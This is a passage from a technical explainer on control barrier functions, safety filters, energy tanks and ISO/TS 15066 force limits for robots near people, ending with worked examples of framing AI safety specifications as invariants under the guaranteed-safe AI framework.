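The true equations are known for the Lorenz fit by Heide and colleagues, so we can check whether the true system stays bounded too. In the ball of radius 45 around (0, 0, 38), the errors in σ, r and β change the velocity by less than 1.6 units if the remaining coefficients are exact. The fitted model's trajectories move inward at more than 10 units everywhere on the ball's surface, so the true system's trajectories cannot leave the ball either.

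Nobody can do the same for the wing from the snapshots alone. They come from the flow's normal oscillation, so they give no bound on the model's error on the surface of a ball much larger than that oscillation.

The same caution applies to the learned ellipsoid in *ECO*. Goertzen and colleagues present it as an outer estimate of the true attractor, and in their Lorenz test the true trajectory stays inside, but that test covers only one recorded trajectory. A rare burst missing from the record could take the real system outside the ellipsoid, while the learned model would stay inside by construction.

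## Enforcing a chosen invariant with barrier functions

So far the equations have determined which sets are invariant, and the task has been to find one. Engineers can often work the other way round. They choose a permitted set first, then act on the system so that the state never leaves it. For a system with a control input u, such as a motor torque or a braking force, the equations are typically

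x' = f(x) + g(x)u

A barrier function h defines the permitted set as the states where h ≥ 0. By Nagumo's condition, the controller must keep h' ≥ 0 wherever h = 0, using only inputs the actuators can deliver.

### From a boundary condition to a filter

A controller that reacts only at the boundary has to switch abruptly, and it may chatter back and forth. Some early methods instead required h' ≥ 0 everywhere, which is too strict. If h is a car's distance from an obstacle, a car 100 m away could never come any closer. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use a condition between these two:

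h' ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(h) = γh, then h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt). So h may fall quickly when it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and it never becomes negative. If a closed and bounded set of the form h ≥ 0 is invariant, then some α satisfies the inequality throughout it, so on such a set the condition is no stricter than invariance.

Where h is negative, the condition requires h to rise. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Control Barrier Functions* that this drives the state back if noise or a modelling error has pushed it out.

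The rate of change of h is linear in u, so a computer can enforce the condition with a small optimisation problem. Let u₀ be the action that some other controller proposes. The *safety filter* solves

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² over u, subject to ∇h·f + (∇h·g)u ≥ −α(h)

If u₀ satisfies the constraint, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the nearest action that does. Ames and Xu's paper cites closely related programs that ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale cars. The proof requires the filtered action to vary smoothly enough with the state, but it does not depend on how the other controller chose u₀, so that controller can be a human driver or a large neural network. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies the method to a full-size aircraft, the VISTA F-16 jet.

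### Braking in front of an obstacle

Suppose a car is driving at speed v towards a fixed obstacle a distance d away, and its brakes can decelerate it at a rate of at most a. Its acceleration u is the input, so d' = −v and v' = u.

No controller can enforce d ≥ 0, the obvious choice of permitted set. With h = d, h' = −v, which does not contain u, so a car that reaches d = 0 while still moving hits the obstacle however hard it brakes at that moment. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that even unlimited actuators cannot enforce a barrier condition that does not contain the input.

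The barrier function has to include the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/(2a)

Now h' = −v(1 + u/a), and full braking makes this zero, so every state in the set has an allowed input. At 10 m/s with a = 5 m/s², the car needs a gap of at least 10 m.

With α(h) = γh, the filter limits the acceleration to a(γh/v − 1). At 10 m/s and γ = 1 per second, this gives:

| Gap | h | Largest acceleration allowed |
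|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

With a larger γ, the filter intervenes later and more abruptly. With γ = 4 per second, it lets the car hold its speed until the gap is 12.5 m.

At a gap of 8 m the formula requires braking at 6 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver, and the car hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. The guarantee that the state returns to the permitted set therefore depends on the actuator having force to spare. Every moving state with h < 0 ends in a collision, so h ≥ 0 is the largest part of d ≥ 0 that any controller can keep the car inside.

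For more complicated machines, the stopping distance may have no simple formula. A common substitute, the high-order barrier function, limits the speed in proportion to the gap, v ≤ κd. With κ = 0.5 per second, the car must keep 20 m away at 10 m/s, twice the necessary distance. With κ = 1 per second, the required gap is 10 m, but staying within the limit can require a deceleration of κv = 10 m/s², twice what the brakes can provide. In 2016 Ames and colleagues called the design of such barriers for limited actuators an open question.

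Barrier functions solved two driving problems with limited forces. For cruise control, the rule was to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front, or about 40 m at 22 m/s. A filter without force limits kept this distance in simulation but exceeded the usual comfort limits on acceleration. Two barrier functions do respect the limits. One is simple but cautious, and the other covers the largest enforceable set if rolling resistance is negligible. For lane keeping, a barrier function applies the stopping-distance formula to sideways motion to keep the car within 0.9 m of the lane's centre.

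### Disturbances and delays

Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, adapt input-to-state stability to permitted sets. Under a disturbance, the state may leave the set, but only by a distance that depends on the disturbance's size. Suppose that a disturbance w of size at most δ adds to the input. For any ε > 0, its effect on h' satisfies

(∇h·g)w ≥ −‖∇h·g‖²/ε − εδ²/4

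If the filter adds ‖∇h·g‖²/ε to the right-hand side of its constraint, then h' ≥ −γh − εδ²/4. The slightly larger set h ≥ −εδ²/(4γ) is therefore invariant.

For example, let h be a robot's distance in metres from a line on the floor that it must not cross, and let the controller set its speed towards the line. A disturbance can add up to 0.2 m/s. With γ = 1 and ε = 10, the filter stops an undisturbed robot 0.1 m before the line, and a disturbed one goes at most 0.1 m past it. A smaller ε reduces the possible overshoot but keeps an undisturbed robot farther from the line. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies this approach to humanoid robots.

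The car needs a different remedy because it has no braking force to spare at the boundary. If its brakes might deliver 0.5 m/s² less than expected, the engineer can use a = 4.5 in the barrier function, which raises the required gap at 10 m/s to 11.1 m. But if a wet road limits braking to 3 m/s², a car travelling at 10 m/s that starts full braking 10 m from the obstacle still hits it at 6.3 m/s.

Digital controllers also act on old measurements, and *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) notes that satisfying the barrier condition only at the sampling times does not guarantee safety. If the car accelerates at 5 m/s² for 0.1 s before the filter can react, it covers 1.03 m, reaches 10.5 m/s and then needs another 11.03 m to stop, so the required gap is about 12.1 m. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) proves more generally that a margin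 proportional to the sampling interval keeps the system safe between samples as well.

### Random disturbances

Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so no fixed margin covers every disturbance. Engineers instead bound the probability that the system leaves the permitted set within a chosen time. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) traces such bounds to Harold Kushner's work in the 1960s.

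Suppose that h never exceeds M and that its expected value after one step is at least q times its present value, with q between 0 and 1. Over K steps, consider the quantity

W = M/q^K − h/q^k

where k counts the steps so far. W is never negative, and its expected value never increases. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a quantity ever exceeds a level L is at most its starting value divided by L. Leaving the permitted set would make W exceed M/q^K, so

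probability of leaving within K steps ≤ 1 − q^K h(0)/M

*Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses this argument. With q = 0.9999 and a start at h = M, the bound is 9.5% over 1,000 steps and 63% over 10,000.

At q = 1 the bound no longer depends on K, so it limits the probability of ever leaving. But then h could not fall on average even from its maximum, so the noise would have to leave h unchanged there, which is true of few machines.

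*A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) also treats the reverse problem, where the engineer picks an acceptable failure probability and computes a controller that meets it.

### Learned barrier functions

Finding h by hand is difficult for a robot with many joints. A neural network can learn h instead, but someone must then check the inequality over the whole region, as with learned Lyapunov functions.

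In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) divide the region into small simplices, the higher-dimensional versions of triangles. On each simplex, they bound the network, its gradient and the equations of motion above and below by linear functions. If these bounds prove the condition on a simplex, the program moves on to the next one. If they disprove it, the network is not a valid barrier. Otherwise the program splits the simplex along its longest edge and tries again.

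The method fully certified all six test networks, including one with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, which took 145 seconds. The hardest case needed three million pieces and 36 minutes. Vertovec and colleagues also ran the SMT solver dReal on four problems. It timed out on two and solved the others in 635 and 1,820 seconds, compared with 1.7 and 5.8 seconds for the new method.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) combines training and checking. Its training loss covers whole sets of states, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid. The test systems include an eight-variable system, on which the established tool FOSSIL succeeded in 80% of its runs.

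Much larger systems can be certified if they have a special structure. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, certified a network of 13,659 oscillators in 13 minutes and a traffic model with 1,000 variables in 9. Their method requires a *monotone* system, in which raising any variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. Raising a variable must also never turn an unsafe state into a safe one, which is natural for traffic, where too many cars are dangerous. Under these conditions, the highest corner of a box of states gives the worst outcome for the entire box, so the computer needs to simulate only a few corners.

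The monotone structure accounts for much of this success. Suppose z is a safe state, and the largest disturbance takes it to a state that is no higher in any variable. Every trajectory that starts at or below z then stays at or below z, and one simulator call is enough to check the condition. The result for 13,659 variables therefore does not show that learned barriers work for general systems of that size. Alavi and colleagues assume monotonicity instead of testing it, and their proof covers the simulator, which may differ from the real network.

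Where a complete check takes too much computation, researchers sometimes check a sample. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) draws random boxes of states for its aircraft models and reports the fraction it can certify. None of the 118 fast starts that its learned barriers admitted ended in a collision. If these starts were independent random draws, the true collision rate could still be as high as 2.5%, at 95% confidence. A hand-designed barrier with a backup check also had no collisions in the 27 fast starts it admitted on the quadrotor.

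### Where filters fail

A filter acts on an estimate of the state. If the car's sensors can be wrong by 1 m in distance and 0.5 m/s in speed, the filter must require a measured gap of about 12 m when the measured speed is 10 m/s. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) observes that most robust barrier methods still assume the controller has access to the true state.

Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, built an allowance for measurement error into the barrier condition and tested it on a Segway with a stereo camera. This approach needs a known limit on the error of each measurement. However, *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions* (2022) argues that one measurement often does not determine the state. For example, a camera image can show where an obstacle is but not how fast it is approaching.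 The controller then needs a program called an observer to estimate the missing variables from a series of measurements, with a proven limit on the observer's error. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) describes another family of methods, which look for an action that is safe for every state in the estimate's range of uncertainty.

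Constraints can also conflict. At 15 m from the obstacle, the filter in the table requires braking at 2.5 m/s² or more. If a second barrier limits braking to 2 m/s² to protect the car from a vehicle close behind, no action satisfies both, so the optimisation problem has no solution. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, give tests that can rule out such conflicts in advance over a whole region. They also identify conflicts that tuning the filter cannot remove. Their tests apply to linear systems, mostly with flat constraint boundaries, so they would not cover the car's curved boundary.

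A filter that always keeps a machine safe can still leave it stuck. Suppose a robot's controller steers straight at a target behind a long wall. The filter removes the motion toward the wall and keeps the motion along it, so the robot slides to the point on the wall nearest the target and stays there. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies such unwanted resting points, along with filtered systems whose states cycle forever or grow without bound. Unbounded growth is possible because the barrier condition only prevents the state from leaving the permitted set, which can itself be unbounded.

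## Energy and force limits for robots working near people

A barrier function can keep a robot clear of an obstacle whose position the controller knows, but nobody can forecast exactly where a worker's hand will be in half a second. Many shared jobs also require the robot and the worker to touch. Designers therefore limit the energy and force that the robot can deliver, so that a collision does little harm. The controller can enforce these limits without knowing what the person will do.

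### Passivity

Let E be the robot's mechanical energy, v the velocity of the point where it touches something, and F the force that its surroundings exert on it there. Energy enters through the motors and through the contact, and friction removes some:

E' = motor power + F·v − friction losses

With the motors off, E' ≤ F·v, so the robot cannot give out more energy than it had at the start plus what it has received. This property is called *passivity*. A controlled robot is passive if the same inequality holds when E also includes the energy stored by the controller, for example in a simulated spring that pulls the arm towards a target.

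Now suppose that the surroundings are passive too, and let S be their energy. They receive the power that the robot gives out, so S' ≤ −F·v. Adding the two inequalities gives

(E + S)' ≤ 0

The total energy never exceeds its initial value, so contact cannot cause vibrations that keep growing. The calculation uses no equations for the surroundings, which may be a steel table, a door or a bag of sand. *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems* (Califano, Rashad and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof of the converse, that every controlled robot that is not passive is made unstable by some passive surroundings.

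A controller can lose passivity without any obviously dangerous command. Suppose it simulates a spring with a stiffness of 900 N/m while the arm moves towards the target and 100 N/m while the arm moves away. Either spring alone would be passive, but the controller adds energy by stiffening the spring when the arm is farthest from the target. Without friction, the swing becomes three times as wide every time the arm passes the target.

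Muscles supply energy, so a person is not passive. The argument still works if the robot dissipates at least as much energy as the person puts in. Otherwise, motion can build up during contact, which would not happen with a table.

### The energy tank

Many useful controllers are not passive, because they change the arm's stiffness or follow a moving target. An *energy tank* makes any of them passive by keeping an account of the energy they use. The tank is just a number T in the control software. If the controller applies a force w while the arm moves at velocity v, the software changes T at the rate

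T' = −w·v

The motor power is w·v, so it drops out of the sum:

(E + T)' = F·v − friction losses ≤ F·v

The robot and the tank together are therefore passive for any w. The tank drains when the motors speed the arm up and refills when they slow it down. Some designs also add the energy lost to damping to the tank. Others cap T, since a long task could otherwise build up a dangerous amount of energy.

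Once T falls to a small reserve ε, the software sets every force to zero except those that refill the tank. In an example from Califano and colleagues, a constant force of 1 N pushes a 1 kg mass, and the tank starts with 1 J. After t seconds the mass has gained t²/2 joules, so the tank is empty after 1.41 seconds. The force then stops, but the mass keeps moving at 1.41 m/s, because an empty tank only prevents the motors from adding energy. The torques that hold the arm up against gravity have to continue even when the tank is empty, or the arm would fall.

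One proposal for avoiding the empty state was to write the tank's energy as e^s, which is never zero for finite s. In the same example, however, s reaches minus infinity at 1.41 seconds, so the tank still empties. Some tasks require a supervising program to refill the tank. Walking, for instance, needs a steady supply of energy, so any fixed initial budget eventually runs out. The reliability of the energy limit then depends on the program's rule for adding more.

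### Wrapping a learned controller

The tank requires only the motor forces and the velocities, so it can be used with a neural network that nobody fully understands. Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, did this in simulation with a network that other researchers had trained to open doors. In each control step, the software subtracted the torque times the change in joint angle from the tank. If the torque stays constant during the step, this is exactly the energy the motors supply, however long the step is. They also disabled refilling, so the tank could only drain.

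The budget was the largest amount of energy the network used in 100 door-opening trials. When an outside force strong enough to exhaust that budget was added, the network's energy use could grow without limit without the tank, but stopped at the budget with it. An empty tank also indicates that the task is not going normally. The wrapper needs no retraining, but if the tank runs out halfway, the robot cannot finish opening the door.

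The tank can also be used during training. On a simulated pendulum, a network trained with a tank eventually scored as well as one trained without it, and used less energy to perform the task after training. During training, the network without a tank used up to almost 50 times as much energy. The network with a tank learned more slowly because each attempt ended if the tank ran empty.

In *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to find its way through a maze by touching the walls. A network trained without energy constraints completed the maze in training but easily broke those constraints when deployed. Training with the constraints reduced the arm's energy use but did not guarantee passivity. Filtering the network's output through an energy tank does guarantee passivity, but it can disrupt the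 learned behaviour. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using both methods. They tested the combination on a real arm, but not with people.

### How much energy is too much

A passive robot can still be dangerous. An energy tank that starts with 100 J makes a robot passive, but it could also let an arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kg reach 6 m/s. The tank does not alter the controller's commands until it is empty, so a large enough tank provides almost no protection even though the robot is provably passive.

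In some designs, a safety routine overrides a passive controller, which destroys passivity, and the designer then adds a tank to restore it. Califano and colleagues question why anyone should use a tank to make a control action passive if it is already safe. They suggest using tanks mainly to measure energy and power, and choosing limits that suit the task and its hazards.

The limit for contact with people can be based on what the body tolerates. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published tolerance values in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. It describes four ways for people and robots to share a workspace. The one that covers collisions is *power and force limiting*. The other three stop the robot when a person enters, slow it as the person approaches, or let the person guide it by hand.

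Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli report in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a critical review of these limits from January 2026, that ISO kept the limits unchanged when it revised its standard for industrial robot systems in 2025. They now also appear in Annex M of ISO 10218-2. The revised standard applies the term "collaborative" only to complete applications, no longer to a robot by itself, because a light, rounded arm may still be holding a blade.

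### From a pain threshold to a speed limit

The specification treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has effective mass m_R, the body part has effective mass m_H, and the spring, with stiffness k, represents soft tissue. Let v be the speed at which they approach each other. Momentum is conserved, so at the moment of greatest compression both masses move at the same speed, m_R·v/(m_R + m_H) if the person was at rest. By then the kinetic energy has fallen by

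½μv², with μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H)

and the tissue has stored it. A spring under force F stores F²/(2k), so

½μv² = F²/(2k), which gives v = F/√(μk)

If F is the largest permitted force, v is the largest permitted speed.

For the chest, the specification gives a force limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. Contacts shorter than half a second may reach twice the force, 280 N, so the energy limit is 280²/(2 × 25,000), or 1.57 J. The robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts, plus the full mass of its load. For the Franka Panda, a common research arm, that is 5.545 kg with no tool attached. The reduced mass of the arm and chest, μ, is then 4.87 kg, and the speed limit is 280/√(4.87 × 25,000), or 0.80 m/s.

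The forearm's effective mass is only 2 kg, so μ = 1.47 kg. According to figures in the 2026 review, the speed limit for a brief contact with the same robot is 1.32 m/s, which gives a contact energy of ½ × 1.47 × 1.32², or 1.28 J. The forearm tolerates less energy than the chest, but the robot may approach it faster because a light forearm moves out of the way.

A body part trapped against a wall or table cannot move away, so we can treat m_H as infinite, which gives μ = m_R. The contact may also last, so the force limit is no longer doubled and the energy limit falls to a quarter. For the forearm, this gives a speed limit of √(2 × 0.32/5.545), or 0.34 m/s.

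| Body part | Brief contact, free to move away | Trapped |
|---|---|---|
| Chest | 0.80 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| Forearm | 1.32 m/s | 0.34 m/s |
| Face | 0.15 m/s | 0.10 m/s |

The values for the face come from the review. They are low partly because the specification does not double the force limit for brief contact with the face or skull.

The specification's method for sustained contact is less conservative than the one in the last column. It lowers the permitted force but still uses 2 kg for the forearm, as though the forearm were free to recoil. This gives a speed of 0.66 m/s, and at that speed the model predicts almost twice the permitted force on a trapped forearm. For the chest the two methods nearly agree, at 0.40 and 0.38 m/s, because a 40 kg mass hardly moves even when it is free to recoil. Zanella and colleagues find the largest differences at the neck, arms and hands, and recommend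 the stricter formula wherever trapping is possible.

If a robot's sensors cannot identify which body part it might hit, its speed limit has to be the one for the face, which is only 0.10 m/s where trapping is possible. The review estimates that the robot could move more than ten times as fast if the sensors showed that only less sensitive parts were within reach and that nothing could trap them, though this estimate also uses a more exact value for the robot's mass. The robot can use the higher limits only if its sensors track the person correctly, so much of the extra speed depends on the kind of information that a fixed energy limit was meant to make unnecessary.

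The speed in the formula is also the relative speed between the robot and the person. A limit on the robot's speed covers a person who is standing still, but someone can run into a stationary robot at 2 m/s. No rule about the robot's motion would keep that collision within the limits.

### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when pain began. The specification draws on these measurements and on earlier German recommendations for workplaces with collaborative robots. Its doubled limits for brief contacts come from other biomechanical experiments, since the Mainz study did not test impacts. According to the specification, the data are limited and the values may change. Later studies have measured pain in impacts and distinguished the point where pain begins from the most pain people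 will bear.

Pain begins below the level that causes injury, so limits based on pain are cautious. Limits based on injury would vary less from person to person, but the data come mostly from dead bodies, crash dummies and reconstructed accidents, and provide little information on bruises and other mild injuries.

The estimate of the robot's mass is also rough, because the mass a person would feel in a collision depends on the arm's posture and the direction of impact. Using half the moving mass lowers the Panda's permitted speed by 10 to 44% on average, depending on the body part. In some postures, however, the true mass is higher than the estimate, so the calculated speed limit is too high.

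Another criticism is that the speed formula is too strict because it assumes a perfectly inelastic collision, in which the robot and the body do not rebound (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023, *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*). According to the 2026 review, the formula does not need this assumption, because the force peaks at greatest compression, before any rebound. This seems right, since the derivation above uses only what happens up to that peak.

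Sharp objects are a more serious problem. The underlying limit is on pressure, and the tabulated forces assume a contact area of up to 1 cm². If a tool touches the skin over a tenth of that area, the permitted force and speed both fall to a tenth. A needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy, so an energy limit alone cannot distinguish them. Zanella and colleagues found no controllers that actively manage the contact area, so engineers have to account for sharp edges in the tool's design and path. The limits also omit the strain of long or repeated contact, such as when a person and a robot carry a heavy object together all day.

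### Tests of tanks under these limits

Benzi and colleagues used an energy tank to enforce the specification's energy limits directly, without a model of the arm's inertia. In their simulation, a robot arm started at rest near a person's chest. The tank held 5.0 J, of which the controller had to keep 3.4 J in reserve, so the arm could never have more than 1.6 J of kinetic energy. When the shoulders became the nearest body part, the software lowered the reserve to 2.5 J, raising the limit to 2.5 J. If someone pushes the arm, the software subtracts that energy from the tank, and once the tank is down to its reserve, simulated damping removes any further energy from the push.

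The arm stayed within both limits. At one point it moved more slowly than the speed formula required, because motion elsewhere in the arm had already used up the allowed energy. A limit on hand speed alone would not have accounted for that energy.

Benzi and colleagues also conclude that the speed formula is needlessly strict, because their arm exceeded the formula's limit of 0.29 m/s near the chest while staying within the energy limit. This comparison is flawed because the two limits use different forces. The energy limit of 1.6 J corresponds to the doubled force of 280 N, but the speed limit of 0.29 m/s can only come from the undoubled 140 N, since with 280 N the arm's effective mass would have to be several hundred kilograms. With 280 N in both calculations, the speed limit is 0.58 m/s.

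Benzi and colleagues only raised the energy limit in their simulation. Lowering it is harder, because an arm that already has 2.5 J must lose 0.9 J before it meets the chest limit, and cutting the motor force to zero does not remove that energy. They leave a proof of safety during such changes to future work.

A limit on total energy does not control how fast the energy arrives. One joule delivered over a second is 1 W, while over a millisecond it is 1,000 W. Many newer energy tanks therefore have a *valve*, a limit on the power that the controller may draw. *Design of an Energy-Aware Cartesian Impedance Controller for Collaborative Disassembly* (Hjorth, Lamon and colleagues, 2023) combines such a valve with a cap of 0.7 J on the sum of the arm's kinetic energy and the energy in its simulated spring. The spring has a stiffness of 900 N/m, so when the arm is at rest the cap takes effect at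 a stretch of 3.9 cm, where the force is about 35 N. Beyond that, the controller softens the spring and the force falls.

This was tested on a real Panda arm that was removing a screw. The screw was 10 mm shorter than the robot's plan assumed, so the screwdriver lost contact while the arm was still pressing down, then hit the workbench. Later a person pushed the arm away and released it, and it hit the bench again.

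| Controller | Impact after losing the screw | Impact after release |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulated spring | 15 N | 18 N |
| Force control with a power-limited tank | 26 N | 34 N |
| Energy cap with a power-limited tank | 1.2 N | 2.6 N |

The controller that hit hardest also had a power-limited tank, so the tank alone does not explain the gentle impacts in the last row. That controller was worse than the force controller at holding a constant force on the screw. Hjorth and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, and they set the limits by hand. They chose 0.7 J from the specification's range of 0.52 to 2.5 J, but the limit for the face must be much lower. At the 0.10 m/s permitted near a trapped face, the Panda has about 0.03 J of kinetic energy.

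Engineers would like strict limits on energy and power at the same time. The 2026 review describes a design that uses barrier functions to restrict both the tank's energy and its power, but the design can tightly enforce an upper limit on only one of them at a time.

Clamping also makes the robot's reaction after contact important. Saqib, Andrade Chavez and Charbonneau (2026), in *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that the specification treats stopping as the only safe response, yet a robot that stops while pressing someone against a wall may leave them unable to get free. They also consider tanks complicated to add to existing controllers. Their alternative is an ordinary controller with a simulated spring and damper, whose spring weakens as the robot's energy E rises. The main factor is

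1/(1 + (E/β)^α)

where β is an energy below the limit and α sets how sharply the spring weakens. The factor is one half at E = β. With β at 80% of the limit and α = 10, it is about 10% at the limit itself. A trapped person can then push the robot away. If the push makes the robot move fast, the controller adds damping, because a stiffer spring would throw the arm back at the person.

Saqib and colleagues tested the controller on TALOS, a full-size humanoid robot, and report that it yielded to pushes and limited the energy as intended. They assume a fixed target position in their stability proof, so it does not directly cover a robot following a moving target.

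## Writing safety specifications for AI actions as invariants

An energy limit on a robot arm protects a worker without a forecast of what the worker will do. Similar limits could restrict AI systems that dose drugs, run a power grid or spend money. Such a limit requires a measurable quantity tied to harm, and nobody knows of one for some of the actions that worry people most.

### The guaranteed-safe AI framework

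In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out a general plan for giving AI systems safety guarantees. They argue that tests alone are not enough, because testers can miss a serious failure. For example, ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release.

The plan has three parts. The *world model* mathematically describes the AI system's surroundings and how its actions affect them. The *safety specification* states precisely which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. The AI system can remain a black box, since the verifier can check its output instead.

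The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, but the model need not be complete. The detail it needs depends on the specification and the system's purpose. It should cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, allow for more outcomes than can occur. Nobody can predict people accurately, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the ways people might behave, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for each of them. The earlier bounds on model error rely on the same approach to disturbances.

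One objection is that the world is too complex or chaotic to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world. They also argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out dangerous plans, good enough world models must be possible. This last argument is weaker, because a system can also succeed without forecasting far ahead, by correcting its course as it goes, as a driver does.

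Including model uncertainty also weakens the safety guarantee over many steps. If the model has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers 1,000 steps guarantees only a 37% probability of safety (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

### Forecasts and invariants

One possible specification is "no harmful future follows from this action". To check it, the verifier has to forecast the action's consequences, which chaos soon makes impossible. If the model allows for errors in the starting state, the range of possible futures widens until it includes harmful ones, and the verifier rejects almost every action.

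The alternative is "the state stays in this set" or "this budget is never exceeded", whatever the disturbance. Let F(x, a, d) be the next state when the system takes action a in state x and disturbance d occurs. The verifier must show that

for every x in S there is an allowed action a such that F(x, a, d) is in S for every permitted d

If the system starts in S and always takes such an action, the state is still in S after one step, and the same argument applies to every later step. Checking a single step is therefore enough to prove that the state never leaves S. For the Lorenz system, nobody can forecast from ordinary measurements whether z will be above 40 at time 30, but any trajectory that starts inside the ball of radius 39.25 stays there, so z never exceeds 77.3.

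Both kinds of specification fit the published framework. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers routinely prove that a robot or drone stays in a safe region. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original paper, explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that specifications will often define which parts of the state space a system may enter, because this is easier than specifying everything people want. The wider use of invariants for AI actions is inferred from these cases. The calculations below for a pump, a tank, a grid and a fishery are illustrations, not published designs.

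### A drug pump

Suppose that an AI system controls a pump that delivers a drug into a patient's blood. Let c be the concentration in mg/L, u the pump rate in mg per hour, V the volume in litres through which the drug spreads, and k the elimination rate constant, the fraction of the drug that the body removes per hour. Then

c' = u/V − kc

A forecast of c requires this patient's k and V, and k may change as the kidneys work better or worse. An invariant requires only lower limits. If V is at least 10 litres, k is at least 0.1 per hour and the software caps u at 5 mg per hour, then at c = 5

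c' ≤ 5/10 − 0.1 × 5 = 0

So a concentration that starts at or below 5 mg/L never exceeds that level, even if k changes from hour to hour, as long as k stays at or above 0.1.

The equation assumes that V is constant. If V can change, for example through dehydration, it is safer to limit the total amount of drug in the body, A = cV. Since A' ≤ 5 − 0.1A, the amount never exceeds 50 mg if it starts at or below 50 mg, and c = A/V stays at or below 5 mg/L while V is at least 10. This starting condition is stricter than c ≤ 5. It excludes a patient with V = 20 and c = 5, who has 100 mg in the body and whose concentration would reach 10 mg/L if V fell quickly to 10.

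The same cap can affect two patients very differently. At 5 mg per hour, a patient with V = 10 and k = 0.1 ends up at 5 mg/L, while one with V = 40 and k = 0.4 ends up at 0.31 mg/L. If the drug only works above 1 mg/L, no fixed rate suits both, because the second patient needs more than 16 mg per hour, which would take the first to more than 16 mg/L.

With a concentration sensor, the software can use a barrier filter. With γ = 1 per hour, the filter limits the pump rate to 50 − 9c, which is 41 mg per hour at c = 1 and 5 mg per hour at c = 5. The second patient can then receive an effective dose. If the sensor can read up to 0.5 mg/L too low, the software must add 0.5 mg/L to each reading. This lowers the limit at a reading of 1 mg/L from 41 to 36.5 mg per hour.

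The guarantee no longer holds if the kidneys fail and k drops to 0.05. With the fixed cap, a concentration of 5 mg/L then rises towards 10 mg/L. It takes ten hours to reach 7 mg/L, so regular blood tests could reveal the problem in time.

### What an invariant needs

The pump example has everything that this kind of specification requires:

- a measurable quantity tied to harm, here the concentration
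- a limit on how fast the quantity can change, here 0.5 mg/L per hour at the capped rate
- an action that keeps it in bounds, here reducing the pump rate
- a bound on the model's error, here the lower limits on V and k

These requirements determine when the system must act. Suppose that harm begins when a quantity q exceeds L. A sensor checks q at intervals of τ, with an error of at most m. Between checks, q can rise at a rate of at most r, including any model error, and after the protective action starts, q can still rise by b. The system must then act as soon as a reading reaches

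L − m − rτ − b

If a reading is just below this threshold, the true value could be higher by m. It could then rise by rτ before the next check and by b after the system acts, which would bring it to L.

For example, suppose a chemical tank overflows at 10 m. The gauge is accurate to 0.1 m, the level can rise by 0.5 m a minute, the software checks it every six seconds, and the inlet valve takes two minutes to close. The software must start closing the valve at 10 − 0.1 − 0.05 − 1, or 8.85 m. The formula also shows when no such rule can work. If the valve took 20 minutes to close, the level could rise by 10 m while it closed, so the software could never safely let the tank start filling.

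The protective action can come from outside the AI system. Ammann describes pairing an advanced controller with a simple backup. The verifier only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the advanced controller's next two steps. If it can't show this, the backup takes over immediately. This turns a long-term safety question into a check over two steps, provided that someone has proved the backup itself safe.

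### Power grids

In an electrical grid, the frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, and equipment starts to disconnect if it falls too far. If the spinning generators store energy E and the grid suddenly loses power P, the frequency f changes at the rate

f' = −fP/(2E)

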